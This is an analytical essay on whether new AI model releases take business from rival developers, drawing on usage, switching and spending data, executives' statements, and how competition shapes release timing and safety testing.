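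MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* concludes from this research that demand for new models rarely comes from other developers' users. That is hard to reconcile with rivals taking four fifths of the share that an old version loses. If the conclusion were generally true, developers who release models frequently would mostly be replacing their own products or finding new work for AI, with little business stealing.

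Differences in what the studies measure, and for how long, help reconcile the two sets of results. The launch studies mostly track total usage, which can keep growing after a rival's release even as share falls. They also cover only the first 20 days after a launch. At the speed of adjustment Zhang and colleagues estimate, only about a third of the eventual shift would have happened by then. If a release would eventually cut a rival's usage by 20%, the fall after 20 days would be around 6%, which is easy to miss in a fast-growing market.

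But the year-long accounting alone can't establish whether rivals' releases take share from an older version. If they do, better releases should take more. Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern over eight-week periods and didn't find it. Each period contained three comparable releases on average, so their effects may have been hard to separate. Until someone separates them, we can be more confident that old versions lose share to newer ones than about how much revenue any single release takes from rivals.

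### Switching by businesses

OpenRouter's buyers are unusual because they chose a service designed for switching. Microsoft's Azure is likely to have more established companies among its customers. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the firms using models through Azure relied on a single model in any given month. Even among firms that used several, most gave one model more than 90% of their work. (Three of the four authors work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.)

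This may not reflect loyalty, because almost all of the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. A firm that wanted to try Anthropic's models would have had to buy them elsewhere, and the purchase would not have appeared in the data. The Azure data are therefore better evidence of how many models firms use than of how often they change developers.

Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, tracks which AI developers its US-heavy customer base pays. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp reports that about 4% of OpenAI's business customers cancelled in January 2026, as did about 4% of Anthropic's. At that monthly rate, about 39% would cancel within a year. About 79% of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI, so Ramp concluded that businesses were adding Anthropic rather than replacing OpenAI with it.

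The equal cancellation rates don't rule out switching, because OpenAI had about twice as many customers to lose. But even if every business that left OpenAI that month had gone to Anthropic, they would have made up less than half of Anthropic's new customers. The rest must have been adding a supplier or buying from these developers for the first time, so Ramp's conclusion holds for most of the growth.

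By April, Anthropic had passed OpenAI, with 34.4% of businesses paying Anthropic and 32.3% paying OpenAI. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier, and that 52% of the businesses using either developer used both. If the 52% applies to the same businesses in April, about 66% of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI, down from 79% in January. The share of businesses buying from both developers had grown, as had the share buying from Anthropic alone.

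The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out that these figures show who gets paid, but not how much. If a company kept a few OpenAI subscriptions but moved all of its programming work to Anthropic, Ramp would count it as a customer of both, even though most of its spending had moved. A lot of business stealing can therefore occur even when few customers cancel.

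Large companies may benefit from having several suppliers for this reason. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) describes how JPMorgan built an AI portal for more than 200,000 employees that can use models from different developers, so that the bank doesn't depend on any one of them. It also reports that only 11% of teams changed provider in a year, while the share of large firms using three or more families of models rose from 68% to 81%. These figures appear to come from investors' surveys, so they deserve some caution. They would also miss a firm that moved work between existing suppliers.

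Moving work to a new model still takes effort. *Prompt Migration* (2025) explains that a model that is better overall can still change how a business application behaves, so programmers have to adapt their instructions to it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites research showing that a higher average score can hide tasks on which the new model does worse. For example, the new model might be worse at reading a particular type of contract, so a bank would have to test it on those contracts before switching.

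That cost may explain why old and new versions are often in use at the same time. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests that buyers keep a version they have already tested, but cautions that a snapshot of usage can't prove it. Buyers might instead prefer the old version's price or style.

Buyers can't put off testing new models forever, because developers stop serving a version after a median of 16 months. A company that has to test a replacement anyway may as well test a rival's model too. Contracts and the effort of connecting another developer's service could still keep it with its current developer, so it probably switches versions faster than it switches developers.

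### Switching by consumers

In consumer apps, the difference between changing versions and changing developers is even larger. Developers usually make a new model the default in their own apps as soon as they release it. Millions of people can stop using the old version in a day without choosing to, and the developer keeps them as customers. Use of old versions may therefore fall faster than on OpenRouter, without any business stealing.

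Consumers try rival apps. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 people who used AI assistants had an average of 2.8 each, and 17.6% used only one. Of the 45 who used Claude, 14 had switched to it as their main assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT. The paper presents this as a sign that switching is easy. But Claude users who had more assistants were less satisfied with Claude, so some of them may still have been looking for one they liked.

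What an assistant already knows about its users can keep them from switching to a competitor. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Google's Gemini for his hobbies because it already knew that he loved birds. He thought he could spend a whole day teaching Claude the same things, but found the idea too annoying. If assistants come to remember more about their users, switching will become harder.

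*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) cites the standard economic result that such costs soften competition and entrench established firms. A small improvement by a rival would then move fewer customers than it does on OpenRouter. We can't estimate how many fewer from the survey, because it counted the assistants people used rather than the ones they paid for, and someone who tries a free rival every week may never change what they pay for.

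## What developers' spending and release decisions reveal

Buyers' switching shows how much revenue a new model could win or save, but a developer may invest for other reasons. Outsiders can't see the forecasts that developers use to choose projects. They have to infer motives from what developers release, what they spend money on and what their executives say. The usual signs of business stealing all have other possible explanations:

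| Sign of business stealing | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| A developer acts soon after a rival's release | Coincidence, because rivals release so often |
| It improves work that models already do | The same improvement may also make new tasks feasible |
| It spends on low prices, free access or advertising instead of a more capable model | These also reach people who have never used a model |
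| It keeps spending when each new model adds little | It may have signed long contracts, or expect later models to add more |

We can learn more from what a developer gives up. If it postpones work on new tasks to improve something its rivals also offer, the improvement mattered more to it at the time.

### How often developers release

A developer's research improves its models a little at a time, but buyers get the improvements in jumps. Zhang and colleagues explain why with a rule for when to release. Every release has a fixed cost, which includes evaluation, safety work and setting up the model to serve customers. The developer can release a slightly better model now, or wait and release a much better one for the same cost. If its rivals stand still, it should wait until:

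research speed × extra yearly profit per unit of improvement / interest rate = yearly profit gain − interest on the release cost

The left side is what the developer gains by waiting, because a better model will earn more every year after its release. The right side is the profit the developer gives up by waiting, minus the interest it saves by paying the release cost later. When that profit just covers the interest, the right side is zero but the left side is still positive, so the developer keeps waiting and holds back some improvements that would pay for themselves.

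The rule assumes that no other release will follow, which makes waiting look better than it is. A developer that can release again in a few months risks only the cost of one extra release by releasing early.

Suppose a rival always sells a model as good as the developer's latest research. Right after a release, the two split a market worth 100 a year evenly. The developer's released model then falls behind by 2.8 units of appeal a year, roughly the pace that Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply. (The other numbers are invented.) The table adds the cost of releases to the revenue lost between them:

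| Time between releases | Yearly loss if a release costs 1 | Yearly loss if a release costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14.9 | 50.9 |
| 2 months | 11.8 | 29.8 |
| 4 months | 14.3 | 23.3 |
| 6 months | 18.2 | 24.2 |

The developer does best by releasing every two months if each release costs 1, and every four months if each costs 4. More expensive safety testing would therefore make releases less frequent, but by much less than the increase in cost.

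Releases on OpenRouter are frequent. Each of the four leading versions that Zhang and colleagues studied faced 48 to 74 comparable releases from rivals, or more than one every two weeks. Each version's own developer also released 7 to 19 successors that were at least as capable.

Ten rivals that ignored one another and each released a model every five months would produce about this pace, so the pace alone doesn't show that developers are reacting to one another. Such frequent releases also make timing a weak test of whether one release prompted another. A version in the top tenth of capability appears about eleven times a year, so if those dates were random, about a third of all days would fall within two weeks after one.

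### OpenAI's code red

In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in a memo to staff, the Wall Street Journal reported. Google had released Gemini 3, a strong competing model, two weeks earlier. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. To free staff for this, OpenAI postponed work on advertising, on agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse.

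This is unusually good evidence of business stealing because it shows that OpenAI took effort away from agents that might have done something new and put it into work that ChatGPT already did. Postponing advertising also suggests that the company cared more about keeping users than about earning money from them immediately.

OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, within two weeks of the memo. Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, told reporters that the extra focus had helped, but that the model had been in the works for many months. If so, the code red could have changed the project's staffing but did not start it.

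Work done to defend market share can still be useful. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it, so if it became faster and more reliable, they would keep nearly all of the benefit. Even if OpenAI acted to protect its position, it may have created more value for users than it took from Google.

Google had declared a code red of its own in 2022, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Trout (2025) cites that episode in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* when describing the race for market share. Google had far more to protect than OpenAI, because chatbots could replace some of the searches that bring in Google's advertising revenue.

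### The risk of spending too little

In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that under-investing in AI was much riskier than over-investing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later made a similar argument on an earnings call: "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting" (Bloomberg, *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors*, 2025). Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, explained why a company has to invest early: "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*, 2026).

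These executives may fear losing customers to rivals, but a company without rivals could reason the same way. Suppose that building too little capacity costs a company 50 in lost profit if demand is strong, and building too much costs it 60 if demand is weak. It should build if the chance of strong demand is above 55%. If it could use spare capacity for something else, so that building too much cost only 15, it should build at any chance above 23%. (These numbers are invented.)

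Zuckerberg cited this kind of reuse in defending Meta's AI spending. He said Meta could profitably use any surplus computing capacity to improve recommendations in its apps and advertising, according to Newsio's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg defends AI spending* (2025).

Some of the 50 in profit that the company loses by building too little may be due to business stealing. If rivals would earn 30 of it, the industry as a whole loses only 20. Leaving buyers' gains aside, the capacity is then worth building for the industry only if the chance of strong demand is above 43%. Between 23% and 43%, the company builds even though the industry would do better if it didn't. Executives don't say how much of the profit they fear losing would go to rivals.

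Zuckerberg wanted Meta to become "the leading frontier AI lab" and was building capacity early in case progress came sooner than expected, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* (2025). Only one company can lead, so Meta would have to overtake the others to reach that goal.

Microsoft explains its spending as a response to unmet demand. On its October 2026 earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood said customers still wanted more than the company could supply, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that capital spending for the quarter was $45.2 billion, below the forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood blamed late deliveries of computing capacity from outside suppliers, so the shortfall was not a decision to spend less.

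If every cloud company is short of capacity, Microsoft's new data centres mostly serve buyers who would otherwise have to wait, and take little business from rivals. But the companies then compete for chips and electricity, so each one's purchases leave less for the others. Hood also said that about three quarters of the spending went on short-lived equipment such as memory chips. This equipment has to earn back its cost quickly, so a company can rely less on finding another use for it later.

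Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a reason closer to frontier creation when he said that businesses will spend more on AI agents as the agents take on more valuable work (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). However, he was speaking to investors and had a strong incentive to emphasise new demand.

Alphabet's priorities are harder to interpret. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that the company's AI investments were "redefining what's possible", and reported growth of 17% in search revenue and 82% in cloud revenue. On the same call, management said that computing capacity goes first to developing AGI and then to Search, YouTube and cloud services, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Putting AGI first could mean that Alphabet's main aim is not to defend its current products, but a better model also helps to defend Search. Alphabet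 was also renting outside capacity to serve large customers at a higher short-run cost, which is easier to explain as an effort to keep those customers.

Three months later, Alphabet's quarterly capital spending reached $51.4 billion, more than the $42.3 billion its operations brought in. Its shares fell nearly 13% in a day, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) linked the fall to Google's difficulty making money from AI search. If an AI answer earns less than the search results it replaces, Google may be accepting lower profits to keep people from leaving for a chatbot.

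Alphabet's spending will probably continue whatever its motive. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031. Outsiders trying to infer Alphabet's motive from its spending in 2029 will need to know how much of that money it had already committed.

### Competing for customers nobody has yet

OpenAI and Meta began competing over personal agents in 2026. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, Fortune reported in December. OpenAI launched them in September for its higher-paying subscribers and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in about six weeks, the broadcaster CNA reported in October.

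These products were so new that neither company had much revenue from them to defend. The two were competing for future customers, who may be hard to win over once they have chosen a rival. Someone who has connected their email and payment accounts to one agent may not want to start again with another. A company that expects this has a reason to lose money at first to sign people up before its rival does.

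Meta's plans fit that account. On the company's October call, Zuckerberg said he aimed to make Muse use computing ten times more efficiently within a year and expected large profits within several years, according to *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026) from the Chinese site 东方财富网. But the plans would also make sense if Muse were a useful product that is expensive to run at first.

Little of the competition here would count as business stealing in the payoff formula, because the rent-shifting term covers only tasks that buyers already pay for. Most of it would fall under the term for a developer's later position. The code red, nine months before OpenAI launched Dots, may also have affected that position, because it delayed work on a personal assistant and shopping agents.

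### Work with little revenue to protect

Business stealing is a less obvious motive for research in mathematics or biology. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 leading models had reached gold-medal level on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Hardly anyone pays for solutions to contest problems, so there was almost no revenue from them to take from a rival. In biology, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that its GPT-6 models could design proteins.

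Such work may earn money in other ways. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) describes how developers might collect royalties on AI-assisted discoveries or own part of the businesses that sell them. A developer paid this way would keep more of the value of a new drug than it could by charging for tokens, which would strengthen its incentive to create new tasks.

Success in mathematics also advertises the model. A software company may not care about contest problems, but it may conclude that a model that can solve them can also handle its code. If the result attracts customers from a rival, part of the developer's return comes from business stealing.

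Investors may be another audience. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the leading developers as commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings and they depend on the market's continued confidence. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a funding round in May 2026. An impressive result could help a company raise money on that scale even if the result brings in no customers.

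Trout adds two motives that don't depend on current customers. Loss-making startups need to keep up with competitors and grow as promised, or their backers may abandon them. Some leaders also appear to believe that whoever wins the race to AGI will decide humanity's future. Anyone who believed this would keep investing even if the market for today's models disappeared.

Meta, a new entrant, released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). In the quarter before the release, its capital spending was $34.9 billion, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Including that spending, Meta used $2.1 billion more cash than it generated.

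Meta makes its money from advertising, so it had little revenue from frontier models to protect. But an entrant's customers must come from its rivals or from people who don't yet pay for AI. Whether business stealing could be the motive therefore depends on how much all companies earn from the tasks in question, not just the one investing. They earn almost nothing from mathematical proofs but a great deal from general-purpose models.

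### Safety testing when rivals are close

Testing takes time, and a delayed model loses customers. At the pace used in the release example, a developer that always tested for one month longer than an equal rival would have 44% of the market instead of 50%, and one that tested for six months longer would have 20%. These estimates probably overstate the losses in most markets, because OpenRouter's buyers switch unusually easily and developers can do some testing while still improving a model. If both developers tested for an extra month, neither would lose share to the other.

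News reports suggest that testing periods have become shorter. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the company had squeezed safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into one week. OpenAI launched that model a day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests it chose the date with Google in mind. The company said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

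The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some people testing OpenAI's newest models had only days to do so, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could be true. Developers now release models more often, and a model that differs only slightly from the previous one may need fewer new tests. To tell whether a developer is testing more efficiently or just rushing, we would need to know which tests it dropped and whether the remaining ones still caught the same problems. The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord may be able to find out.

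Trout treats such reports as evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, and cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should have a higher priority. The survey shows that experts are dissatisfied, but not that competition causes their dissatisfaction. Trout argues that the law should require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, and works for a company that insures AI risks.

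Evidence suggests that developers will accept some extra cost. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies also published or updated plans that year for managing serious risks. Most of these measures are voluntary, so a company under pressure could weaken them.

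OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also says it will keep protecting the public better than the other developer does.

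This clause resembles Tan's argument that one player's restraint achieves little if its rival deploys an equally dangerous system. The clause doesn't mention lost customers, and a rival with good safeguards could take half of OpenAI's business without triggering it. But it would also suit a company that wanted to defend its market share, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the conditions applied.

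Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and, according to Time magazine, dropped a promise to hold back models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while competitors pressed ahead. The new version commits Anthropic to at least match its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

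A leader loses less by slowing down than a follower does, since it can use up some of its lead without falling behind. But a developer has to judge its position without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. If every developer adopted a policy of slowing down only when it was ahead, and each believed that another was ahead, none would slow down.
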